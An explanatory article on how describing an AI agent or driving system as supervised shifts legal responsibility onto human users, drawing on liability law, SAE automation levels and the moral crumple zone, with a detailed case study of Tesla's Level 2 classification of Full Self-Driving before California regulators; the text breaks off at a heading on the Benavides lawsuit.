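# Understating an AI agent's autonomy so that legal responsibility stays with its human user

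## How responsibility depends on the way a system is described

Understating autonomy means describing an automated system as needing, or receiving, more human control than it does. This matters more now that companies sell AI agents, which use an AI model to plan and take actions, such as running code or buying goods, toward a goal that a person sets. When an automated system causes harm, courts and regulators ask who was in control. If they accept that a person was supervising it, that person is more likely to be blamed, and the company that built the system has a better defence. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Tesla's filings with California regulators, in which the company classed its driving software as driver assistance.

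A cautious description can be accurate, since many systems do need supervision. A company that makes this clear helps its customers. Documents that show why a company chose its words are rare, so it makes sense to compare what the company said with what its system did, and to treat the motive as a separate question that often goes unanswered.

A hypothetical agent runs the back office of a small hotel, where it answers guests' complaints, orders supplies and adjusts the building's controls. Its developer could sell it as "an assistant you supervise" or, with the same code and settings, as "a worker that acts for you". One night several guests complain of cold showers, the agent raises the boiler's temperature too far, and a guest scalds her hand. The night manager finds the change in a log the next morning. The software did the same thing however it was sold, but the legal arguments will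 differ. If the developer sold an assistant, its lawyers will argue that the manager failed to supervise it. If the developer sold a worker, the hotel will argue that it bought the agent so that staff wouldn't have to watch it overnight.

### Who can be liable, and on what grounds

The guest could seek compensation from the developer that built the agent, the hotel that put it to work (the deployer), or the manager who gave it tasks (the user), but not from the agent itself. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, explains that current law has no separate regime for AI agents and treats them as tools, much like older software. If none of these people or companies has to pay, the guest bears the loss, because losses remain where they fall. Herbosch calls this the most basic rule of tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract.

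Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. What counts as reasonable depends on what a party controlled and what it could foresee, and the way a system is described affects both. If the developer sells the agent as an assistant that needs supervision, the hotel has been told that someone should check boiler changes before they take effect. A manager who ignores this looks careless, and the hotel, as his employer, is legally responsible for his carelessness. If the developer sells the agent as a worker, the hotel has a reason to leave it alone, and the developer can hardly deny having foreseen that the hotel would do so.

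Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion from economics, arguing that the care a deployer owes should rise as the developer's information lets the deployer make better choices. On that view, an honest supervision label properly moves some responsibility to the hotel, but a label describing supervision the product doesn't allow should move very little. If the agent changes the boiler settings at three in the morning and reports it at seven, the manager had no chance to supervise the change. When nobody can follow an agent's reasoning, Herbosch also notes, oversight is limited to checking its outputs, and checking every output by hand would remove much of the reason for having the agent.

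Product liability makes producers or sellers pay for harm that a defective product causes. If a product left the factory different from its design, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Disputes about software usually concern the design or the warnings, which US courts judge by a standard closer to negligence, asking whether the maker could have foreseen the use and whether a safer design was available. A supervision label serves as both a statement of proper use and a warning. It protects the maker less than it appears to, because makers generally have to account for foreseeable misuse, and because in much of the United States a warning does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. The guest could argue that a hard upper limit on water temperature would have cost almost nothing. Her claim could still fail if the court decided that software is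 not a product, a question on which US lawyers disagree. Product liability also mostly excludes purely financial loss. Agents' mistakes will often cost money without injuring anyone, so contract terms will govern many of them.

The remaining ground is responsibility for someone who acts on one's behalf. An employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Outside contractors usually answer for themselves, and courts tell employees from contractors largely by asking who had the right to control how the work was done. Strictly, this ground requires a person in the employee's place, and Herbosch considers it misplaced to discuss it for AI agents. The analogy is still tempting, and if the agent is treated as the hotel's worker, the hotel answers for it as it would for a porter. Describing the agent as "a worker that acts for you"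 therefore helps the hotel on negligence, because it makes leaving the agent alone reasonable, but hurts the hotel here. To hold the developer responsible on this ground, the guest would have to describe the agent as a contractor's service that only does jobs for the hotel, while the developer runs it, updates it and can switch it off. That description is plausible for an agent that runs on the developer's own servers.

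Wording matters this much partly because the facts about control can be unclear. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, place agents between a mere tool and a fully independent actor. The user sets the goal and the limits, the agent chooses the steps, and its choices vary from one run to the next. In their example, a research agent might use different sources from the ones its user explicitly specified. They conclude that in many cases nobody can work out afterwards which contributions came from the person and which from the machine. This seems too strong for the hotel, where a log would show what changed the boiler. It is more convincing for a document that a person and an agent have revised together over fifty exchanges.

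### The levels of driving automation

The vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine divide control is most developed for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the scale in general use in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. Researchers have since proposed comparable scales for AI agents.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
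|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, steps in; still the driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Need not supervise, but must take over on request or after an evident fault |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself | Rides as a passenger |
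| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Rides as a passenger |

The important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3, where the person stops being the driver for as long as the system is running. SAE International's position is that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and express the manufacturer's design intention. According to its 2021 text, no set of tests could conclusively identify or verify the level of an automated driving feature. For example, a test can show that a car stopped for a cyclist a thousand times in a row, but not whether the manufacturer expects the driver to be watching for the next one.

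How people behave on the road therefore doesn't change a system's level of automation. A driver who stops paying attention to a Level 1 system is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new short descriptions, including one of Level 2 as driver support with "continual driver supervision necessary". It keeps the principle that a person's role is the one the design calls for, whatever the person actually does. If most owners of a Level 2 car stopped supervising it, the car would still be Level 2.

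The 2021 text contains some protection against understating. SAE International calls it incorrect to classify a feature as Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it during road testing, if its maker is designing it to drive without supervision at Level 4. But design intent can be hard to prove, because the evidence is in engineering plans and internal documents, which the company holds, and sometimes in its executives' public statements.

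The Level 2 classification is also partly testable. SAE International explains that the driver must supervise a Level 2 feature because the feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, and someone could check how many events it cannot handle and how serious they are. But every system fails to handle some events, and the 2021 text sets no threshold beyond which a system is too good for Level 2. It describes the elements of each level as minimum capabilities. A footnote acknowledges that a maker may limit the conditions in which a feature operates for business reasons unrelated to the technology, including "risk management strategies". The footnote does not cover the choice of level, though it is easy to imagine a maker choosing a level for the same reasons.

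SAE International calls its levels technical rather than legal, but it lists answering questions of scope for laws and regulations among the scale's purposes, and governments have used it that way. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* describes the federal policy of September 2016, which made manufacturers responsible for determining their own systems' levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, would review the designations and advise a manufacturer if it disagreed. This review is a check on manufacturers, but the regulator has no measurement to support a disagreement.

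### The moral crumple zone

People can end up with the blame for automation even when no one disputes how the system is labelled. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a human operator who had limited control protects the technology by absorbing the blame. Elish writes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

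Elish's earliest case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators misread the signals they did have and shut off emergency pumps that would have limited the damage. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made errors, but objects that the coverage focused on them and overlooked the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored recurring trouble with the filter that set off the accident.

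Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, then put the plane into a stall and did not recover. Elish discusses the crash alongside US rules. For certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over, and a federal regulation makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft. If the equipment is defined as having worked, the only fault left to find is the pilot's. A developer that defines its agent as a supervised assistant invites the same inference, that the supervisor should have caught whatever the agent did wrong.

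Elish also discusses the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian. Video showed the safety driver glancing down before the impact. The local police chief soon said that Uber would likely not be at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the driver. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and how the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

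Elish acknowledges that the crumple zone concept has limits. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although she suggests that the two can interact, for instance when people who believe an accident was their fault don't use their legal rights. Some accidents produce no crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The machine's operators could not see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard of it, months of inquiry had already implicated the manufacturer. Most importantly, a crumple zone can form without anyone wanting it, so finding one is poor evidence that a company planned it.

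### What a developer gains from a smaller share of the harm

The share of liability a developer bears affects whether it adds safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent causes an expected $50 of harm per user each year, and a safeguard costing $20 per user would halve it. The safeguard is worth adding because it prevents $25 of harm for $20. A developer that bears 10% of the harm would save only $2.50 by adding it and so would skip it, while one that bears 90% would save $22.50 and add it. The developer saves more than the safeguard costs only if it bears more than 80% of the harm.

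Now suppose the developer's share falls from 90% to 10% because of how it describes its product. Its yearly cost per user drops from $42.50 (the safeguard plus 90% of the remaining harm) to $5. Wording rarely shifts liability that cleanly, but the $37.50 difference gives an idea of the financial incentive to understate autonomy, whether or not any given company acts on it.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, model how people pay less attention to a machine the less often they have to step in. In their worked example, a person must act every time without AI, 60% of the time with a low-autonomy system and 20% of the time with a high-autonomy one. As attention drifts, the expected harm each time the person acts rises from 10 without AI to 20 with the low-autonomy system and 30 with the high-autonomy one. Overall expected harm is therefore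 10 without AI, 12 with the low-autonomy system and 6 with the high-autonomy one. The low-autonomy system is the most dangerous of the three, although it saves enough human effort to be worth using.

Liability then determines which system the manufacturer builds. If users bear all the harm, it earns 11 from the low-autonomy system and 7 from the high-autonomy one, so it builds the worse product. If the manufacturer bears all the harm, the profits become −1 and 1, so it builds the better one. But under full liability it can earn more, 2, by raising its price and selling only to the 75% of users who understand their own inattention. The other quarter then go without a system that would have made them safer. Obidzinski and Oytana add that with somewhat higher development costs, the manufacturer might not develop the system at all.

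So far this favours making developers bear most of the harm. One reply is that users can often prevent harm more cheaply. Suppose a user could avert $20 of the $50 in harm by spending $4 worth of time a year checking the agent's riskier actions. A user who bears only 10% of the harm would save just $2 by spending that $4, so won't bother. Courts can respond by reducing or refusing compensation to careless users. Herbosch recommends combining such a rule with strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for developers of highly complex systems.

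A more radical reply is that how the law divides responsibility may not matter, because informed buyers would pay less for a risky product. A buyer who expects to bear 90% of the harm would pay up to $22.50 extra for the version with the safeguard. The developer would also save $2.50, for a total benefit of $25. This is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer adds it and raises the price. Herbosch accepts this argument for well-informed deployers who freely choose an agent and bear the harm themselves.

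The market stops providing the safeguard when buyers underestimate the risk too much. A buyer who expects only $10 of harm would pay just $4.50 extra, which is too little. On these figures, buyers must expect at least $39 of the $50 in harm before the market provides the safeguard. Mistakes of that size seem likely with agents because, as Herbosch points out, a developer that can't fully predict its system's behaviour can't fully inform buyers about it either. Obidzinski and Oytana's inattentive users make the same mistake about themselves. A supervision label might correct such errors by warning buyers that the agent can fail, but it might also make them worse if buyers conclude that their own care will control the risk.

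The reply can also fail for strangers to the contract. The scalded guest didn't choose the agent and never saw its label. If the hotel has to compensate her in full, it will consider the risk when it buys, and the market argument still holds. If the hotel took enough care to escape liability, or has no money, she bears the harm and it doesn't affect the price anyone pays. For the case where the hotel has no money, Obidzinski and Oytana refer to an earlier model by Hay and Spier, in which the manufacturer covers whatever the consumer can't pay. Herbosch's example of a stranger is a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. She can't adjust her behaviour to a system she doesn't know is there, so he would aim the incentives at the developer and the deployer. But he cautions that such systems can also benefit people who pay nothing for them, so a developer that pays for all the harm and collects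 only part of the benefit may build too little.

### Understating and overstating

The opposite error is to overstate a system's autonomy. A company might do this to sell the system or, after an accident, to suggest that the machine acted by itself and that nobody at the company is to blame. SAE International's committee advises against the words "autonomous" and "self-driving", partly because people misapply such terms to Level 1 and Level 2 systems.

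When a machine's autonomy is overstated, people who believe the description stop watching a machine that still needs supervision. When it is understated, people remain answerable for supervision that they don't do, or couldn't usefully do. The same machine can be described both ways at once, sometimes by different people. Elish quotes a 1986 article on the Airbus A320 in which an aviation expert promised that the computers would protect the plane from "any dumb moves by the pilot". US regulation meanwhile kept the pilot responsible for the aircraft.

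A single company can also do both, because it speaks to several audiences. The hotel agent's developer might advertise a worker that acts for you, write in its terms that the customer must review every action, and assure a regulator that the product only supports human decisions. This isn't always dishonest, since the advertisement may describe what the agent can do without help, while the terms describe how the company wants customers to run it. Whether the descriptions are accurate depends on how the agent runs as shipped. If it stops and asks before it touches the boiler, the terms are accurate and the advertisement exaggerates slightly. If it acts overnight and reports in the morning, the terms describe supervision that doesn't happen, and the guest's lawyer can use the advertisement to show that the developer expected hotels to let the agent run unsupervised.

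## Tesla's driver-assistance classification in California

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on city streets and freeways. Tesla classifies it as Level 2 on the SAE scale, so the person at the wheel counts as the driver. In July 2025 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in California in cars that run FSD, with a driver in every car. Two state agencies have authority over such a service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which autonomous vehicles may use public roads and licenses carmakers and dealers. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers for pay.

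In August 2025 the commission opened Rulemaking 25-08-013, a proceeding on passenger service in autonomous vehicles. Its scope included driver-assistance systems (CPUC, 2025), so Tesla had reason to explain what kind of product FSD was. Tesla did so in four sets of comments between October 2025 and February 2026.

### What Tesla told buyers, riders and regulators

Tesla described its driver-assistance software most boldly to buyers. From May 2021 its website offered "Full Self-Driving Capability" alongside Autopilot, a more basic package. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the site described a system designed for whole journeys, with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla has since renamed the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and its support pages tell drivers to watch the road. Its advertising still emphasizes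 the independence the software offers users. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a video that Tesla posted in July 2026, in which a 93-year-old San Diego woman uses a car with the software to run errands and visit her family. That March, Tesla reposted a video of an 87-year-old trying the software and wrote that it "can give you back your freedom".

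Tesla markets its ride service as "Robotaxi". EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* quotes the app's terms, in which Tesla tells riders that a California ride has "a safety driver using FSD (Supervised)". "Safety driver" is an odd term for someone driving a Level 2 car, who is simply the driver, because the industry generally uses it for a person who monitors an autonomous car during testing.

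Tesla described FSD most cautiously to regulators. In October 2025 Tesla (2025) told the commission that the driver "remains fully responsible for the driving task" and is "the primary safeguard". By then it had completed over 40,000 rides in the state, and drivers had switched FSD on at some point in almost all of them. In January Tesla (2026) added that it lacked the permits to run autonomous rideshare vehicles in California. In February Tesla (2026) agreed with the ride-hailing company Lyft that Level 2 cars "should remain outside the scope" of the commission's autonomous-vehicle programmes.

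Two competitors also asked the commission to regulate marketing. Uber asked for rules on how carriers describe Level 2 cars, and Waymo, which runs taxis with no driver, proposed barring Level 2 services from calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla (2025) called such rules redundant in its November 2025 reply to Uber, and in February it called Waymo's version "wholly unnecessary". It argued that state law already prohibits misleading advertising, that the DMV can enforce that law, and that the commission would exceed its authority over autonomous vehicles by regulating Level 2 marketing, but not that "robotaxi" accurately describes a car with a driver in it.

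Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* concludes that Tesla wants the legal treatment of a supervised system and the marketing benefits of an autonomous one. Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, since a company can believe both that its cars need drivers and that one advertising regulator is enough. But if the commission accepts both, Tesla can keep using the name without taking on the duties the name suggests.

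In a footnote to the February filing, Tesla wrote that it had operated "an autonomous rideshare service in Austin, Texas" since June 2025. The filing's statements about drivers and Level 2 concern California, though EVXL reads the filing as an admission that the Austin service also runs at Level 2 with drivers in the cars. Electrek reported at the time that the Austin fleet had roughly 42 cars and was still almost entirely human-supervised. If that is right, Tesla overstated the autonomy of its Texas service in the same document that classed its California service as driver assistance.

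### How a Level 2 label answers a question about capability

California's permit system applies to autonomous vehicles as defined in section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code. The section excludes cars whose assistance systems "are not capable, collectively or singularly," of driving "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". The DMV's regulation similarly treats a vehicle as autonomous if its technology "has the capability of performing the dynamic driving task" with no person controlling or monitoring it. The dynamic driving task is steering, controlling speed and responding to traffic from moment to moment. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling in the same proceeding, quotes the DMV's test.

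The clause that Tesla quotes from section 38750 does not mention SAE levels, although EVXL reports that in practice California draws the line at Level 3. Tesla connects the clause to the levels in footnotes to its November and February filings, where it writes that state law excludes Level 2 vehicles from the definition and cites the section as proof. By this reasoning, FSD is a Level 2 system because Tesla designs it for a driver who watches the road. A Level 2 car needs a person to monitor it, so it is not capable of driving without monitoring and falls outside the section.

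A Level 2 car "needs" monitoring in the sense that its maker's design calls for it, while section 38750 concerns what the car could do if nobody monitored it. Makers usually call for supervision because the system would fail without it. But SAE International's levels are assigned rather than measured, so a company that relies on the label alone has stated its design intent without establishing what the car can do.

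"Capable" is also vague, because the clause doesn't specify how often a system can fail and still qualify. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system needs a driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles and that a typical trip is ten miles long. It would finish 99 trips in 100 without help, so an owner could reasonably call it capable of driving. Over 12,000 miles a year it would also need help 12 times, perhaps at a junction with a lorry coming, so a regulator could just as reasonably call it incapable.

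The systems that section 38750 lists as assistance include adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, parking aids, help in traffic jams and "other similar systems". Critics of Tesla's reading could argue that software that crosses a city by itself does not look much like any of these. Tesla can reply that similarity depends on the clause about capability, so they would still disagree about how to read that clause.

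The more serious objection comes from the SAE standard's rule that a feature under development for Level 4 does not drop to Level 2 because a test driver supervises it. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* recounts that Tesla long promised buyers their cars would eventually drive without supervision. According to EVXL, its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed in December 2025 that the unsupervised version was "pretty much solved". On this view, California's paid rides could be road tests of a Level 4 product. EVXL reports that Tesla already held an initial DMV permit but by March 2026 had not applied to the commission for permission to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles. Tesla's best answer is that the supervised version is a separate product, sold for use with a driver, and that a company may sell one feature while it develops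 another. That answer depends on how much the two versions differ, and Tesla doesn't compare them in its filings.

California's regulators have so far accepted the classification. Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director at the commission, said in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", and compared a Tesla ride to one with an Uber driver who happens to use FSD. The DMV wrote in December 2025 that cars with Tesla's features could not operate as autonomous vehicles in 2021, when Tesla advertised the features, and still could not. Waymo, a competitor, also accepted that a Level 2 car requires a human driver to supervise and be ready to take over. It asked for more rules on such cars but did not ask the commission to reclassify them.

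### What the classification spares Tesla

Waymo needs approval from both the DMV and the commission to expand. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reports that the commission approved Waymo's wider service area in August 2026. The DMV had approved the same places in 2025. Waymo also has to submit data once it is operating. Tesla listed much of this data in its November 2025 filing, arguing against extending the reporting duty to Level 2 cars. Highways News's *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* describes a more recent requirement to report "stoppage events", in which a car gets stuck. According to EVXL, the threshold is two minutes or any need for remote intervention.

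| Requirement | Waymo's driverless service | Tesla's Level 2 service |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the roads | DMV permit for autonomous vehicles | No permit specific to Level 2 |
| Permission to carry passengers | Charter-party permit, plus the commission's autonomous-vehicle authorisation | Charter-party permit, the kind a limousine company holds |
| Passenger safety plan for rides without a driver | Yes | No |
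| Public description of where and when the cars can operate | Yes | No |
| Quarterly data on trip times, places, miles and vehicles | Yes | No |
| Reports of cars that get stuck | Yes | No |
| Crash reports | To the commission, with time, place, collision type and any citation | To the federal regulator, for more serious crashes |
| Data on when people took over from the software | To the DMV | No |

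A car can be classed as autonomous even with a driver on board. The commission has programmes for such vehicles, and Waymo had proposed that Level 2 carriers file the same quarterly reports as companies in one of those programmes. Two cars in San Francisco could therefore both be driven by software with an attentive person behind the wheel, yet a company would have to report trips only for the one classed as autonomous.

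Tesla objected that equal reporting would "conflate distinct technologies" and give the commission too much data of little value. It warned that carriers might stop using assistance systems that save lives, and said it knew of no other state with such a rule. It also said the commission can demand information about a particular trip at any time and can consult the crash reports that carmakers must send to the federal car-safety regulator. These points are fair for a lane-keeping aid in a hired Toyota but weaker for a service whose drivers use the software on nearly every ride. Elsewhere in the proceeding, Tesla itself objected to treating all Level 2 systems alike, arguing that uniform driver-training rules would ignore each system's "unique design and performance".

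The federal reports are also a poor substitute. In a letter to the regulator published in June 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that companies don't have to disclose how many miles their vehicles travel, so crash rates can't be calculated. They also wrote that Tesla routinely withholds details of FSD crashes as confidential business information. In its October filing, Tesla mentioned three reported events in the California service and judged that the software had caused none of them. In one, a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path, and in the other two, another driver hit a Tesla from behind. Three events in 40,000 rides is a better record if the rides were long, but Tesla gave no mileage.

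The public instead gets Tesla's own comparison. Tesla told the commission that a driver with FSD engaged is "seven times less likely to be involved in an accident". The senators, relying on a Reuters investigation, objected that Tesla counted only crashes that set off airbags in its own cars, but compared them with a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them less severe. They also objected that Tesla compared its relatively new cars with an ageing national fleet. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of the impact, while the federal rule uses thirty. Even a perfect version of the statistic would measure the software and an attentive driver working together, so it couldn't show what the software can do alone, which is the question in section 38750.

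Data on driver takeovers could provide the best test of whether Tesla's classification of FSD is right. Companies must report takeovers to the DMV for cars they run as autonomous vehicles under its permits, but Tesla's classification exempts it from reporting them for FSD. Electrek notes that Tesla has never released comprehensive figures.

Tesla also used the Level 2 label to oppose extra insurance for carriers that use such systems, arguing that the driver "retains responsibility for the driving task at all times". It opposed a rule that drivers get a passenger's consent before switching on FSD, because under the SAE standard the driver decides whether to engage a Level 2 system. It did accept that carriers should warn passengers in advance and that a driver should respect a request to drive manually.

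Classifying the software as driver assistance hardly moves responsibility away from Tesla in its ride service. Tesla built the software, runs the service and trains the drivers, and if the drivers are its employees, it would be liable for their carelessness anyway. The benefit to Tesla is mainly regulatory. A private owner who uses the same software has no employer to share liability, so a label that makes the owner the driver can determine who pays.

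### The December 2025 blackout

On 20 December 2025 a widespread power cut hit San Francisco. In a blackout, Waymo's cars are designed to ask a remote employee for confirmation before going through an intersection. The staff received so many requests that they fell behind, and cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections. The commission asked other companies whether they had experienced similar trouble. Tesla replied that all its rides had finished without interruption, and it credited its software, which it described as "exhaustively trained" for such situations. Tesla said that FSD treats dead traffic lights as four-way stops. In the next sentence it added that the driver could have overridden the system at any time, because the cars operate at Level 2.

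Electrek's simpler explanation is that Tesla's cars coped because people were driving them. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, because Tesla did not disclose how many drivers took over that day. If few did, the software handled a situation that had stranded part of a Level 4 fleet, which is some evidence that FSD is capable in the sense of section 38750. If many did, the Level 2 label looks apt and the drivers deserve the credit. Tesla credited the software but left the responsibility with the drivers. These positions could both be right only if the drivers were needed as a backup but seldom had to act.

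One evening is weak evidence either way. Waymo's service failed because it had too few remote staff, so the blackout doesn't show that Tesla's software drives better. Putting a person in each car is expensive, but a fleet staffed that way is hard to overwhelm because every car has someone who can decide what to do at a junction.

### The DMV's case over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

While Tesla described FSD to one agency as driver assistance, another, the DMV, accused it of advertising its assistance features as if they amounted to autonomous driving. The DMV filed the accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023, after an investigation that began in 2021. Tesla's first defence, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported, was that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016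 and had let them stand. Tesla also claimed that the First Amendment protected the names as free speech.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla in a proposed decision that November. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* quotes the judge as saying that the name "Autopilot" belongs to a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

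The DMV adopted these findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the judge's proposed penalty, a 30-day suspension of both licences. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer licence suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In January 2026 it dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had complied and would keep its licences.

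By then Tesla had asked a Los Angeles court, in a complaint dated 13 February, to vacate the order, which Tesla said "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). According to ArcaMax, Tesla wants to regain the right to use both names. No ruling on the suit had surfaced by early December 2026. In a separate dispute over self-driving claims, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

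Tesla's complaint is dated the same day as its CPUC filing, in which it argued that a rule on "robotaxi" was unnecessary because the DMV could already punish misleading advertising. Tesla was telling the CPUC to rely on the DMV's enforcement while asking a court to undo the main example of it.

The DMV case concerns overstating autonomy, but Tesla can use it to defend itself against a charge of understating. By finding the name "Full Self-Driving" false, the DMV committed itself to the view that the software needs a driver, so it would now struggle to argue that the same cars had been autonomous all along. Tesla could defend the old name by proving that the cars do drive themselves, but that would defeat its own position on permits. According to Electrek, Tesla instead argues in its complaint that the DMV never proved that anyone was confused about whether the cars were safe without a human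 at the wheel.

Tesla hired a polling expert for the hearing, and Electrek reports that his poll found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the systems' names about what the systems could do. Electrek, a frequent critic of the company, gives neither the number of people polled nor the questions. The figure has too little detail to show how drivers behave, and it concerns names that Tesla has since dropped or changed, so it can't show whether "(Supervised)" has helped. It still carries some weight because Tesla, which paid for the poll, would have preferred a low number. Although Tesla can point out that the other two-thirds were apparently not confused, a large number of cars would be involved if even a tenth of owners thought they could stop watching the road.

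When Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the product's name, it made the name more accurate. As a side effect, the change made the driver's duty harder to deny, because an owner who stops watching the road can no longer claim that the name implied he could.

### How much driving owners leave to the software

Tesla's figures for California show that drivers turned FSD on during nearly every ride, but not how long they used it. The company also claims 1.1 million FSD subscribers, a total that, according to Electrek, includes people who bought the package outright years ago. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (August 2026) describes Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco who estimates that he relies on the system about 95% of the time. On one trip, his car passed a construction zone, climbed Twin Peaks and parked at a viewpoint. His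 score in Uber's app, which tracks braking and acceleration, had risen from 70% to 98%.

That is one enthusiast's estimate, and TechSpot's headline somewhat overplays it. It also measures how often the software was driving, not how often it could have driven without help. A driver who takes over for five seconds to avoid a collision would still report using FSD for nearly the whole journey.

Supervision is possible in a Tesla in a way that it was not for the hotel's night manager. The driver sits at the controls and can switch the software off at any moment. A cabin camera now checks whether he is watching the road, where earlier versions relied on pressure on the steering wheel. If he does not show that he is attentive, FSD switches off and he can't restart it until the next drive. These checks suggest that Tesla wants drivers to supervise in practice, though it may have added them because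 of regulators and lawsuits.

There is also good evidence that FSD needs supervision and does not belong in the same class as a driverless taxi. In October 2025 the federal regulator opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas, after linking FSD to 58 incidents that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. It is looking at cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. In March 2026 it stepped up a separate inquiry into nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software failed to detect that glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. By the regulator's analysis, Tesla's later update would have made a difference in only three of the nine. In Austin, Osmonbekov reports, Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, even though most of the cars still had human supervisors.

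The same investigations also give reason to doubt that drivers can always supervise the software. One question in the red-light inquiry is whether there was "prior warning or adequate time for the driver to respond". If a car enters a junction against the light without warning, even a driver who is watching may react too late. As the software improves, such moments become rarer and, on Obidzinski and Oytana's account of inattention, drivers become less ready for them. Older drivers are a particular worry, given how Tesla advertises. Osmonbekov cites research from the University of Iowa in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more often at fault in crashes at traffic signals than those aged 45 to 64, possibly because of slower reactions or declining sight. Supervising FSD requires both quick reactions and good sight. The label can therefore be right that the software needs a supervisor, yet leave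 responsibility with some people who can't realistically supervise it.

### Evidence of motive

Neither Tesla's filings nor the DMV's announcements contain direct evidence of why the company classified FSD as Level 2. The judge's remark about "intentionally using ambiguity" concerned the marketing name, which exaggerated what the car could do, and shouldn't be applied to the classification.

The critics infer their case from the benefits to Tesla. Electrek argues that Tesla gets lighter regulation from one description and a better story for customers and investors from the other. The benefits are real, as the table of requirements shows, but Tesla would also get them if the Level 2 label were accurate. Tesla's opponents in the proceeding had interests of their own. The reports that Waymo asked the commission to require from Level 2 carriers, for example, would have raised a rival's costs.

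Tesla came closest to citing legal responsibility as a reason in its February argument against asking passengers for consent, where it suggested that a consent rule might "create confusion as to liability". It didn't explain whose liability it meant or what the confusion would be. The remark shows that someone at Tesla was thinking about who would be liable for a crash while drafting comments on Level 2, which is normal for a document of this kind.

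The Austin footnote fits badly with the idea that Tesla always describes its cars to keep the blame on a driver. In Texas, Tesla called a service "autonomous" while it still had human supervisors, and gave up some of the protection that a Level 2 label would have offered. A better guess may be that Tesla uses the boldest description it can in each place without needing a permit it doesn't have. That is also an inference, and confirming it would take internal documents.

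## The Benavides verdict and other lawsuits over supervised driving

Tesla has often argued in court that the driver is to blame when a privately owned Tesla crashes with driver assistance switched on. *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial in Miami in July 2025, was the first case in which a jury found the company's Autopilot software defective. The court documents describe in detail what Tesla told drivers, what its system did, and what one driver believed about the system.

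### The crash on Card Sound Road

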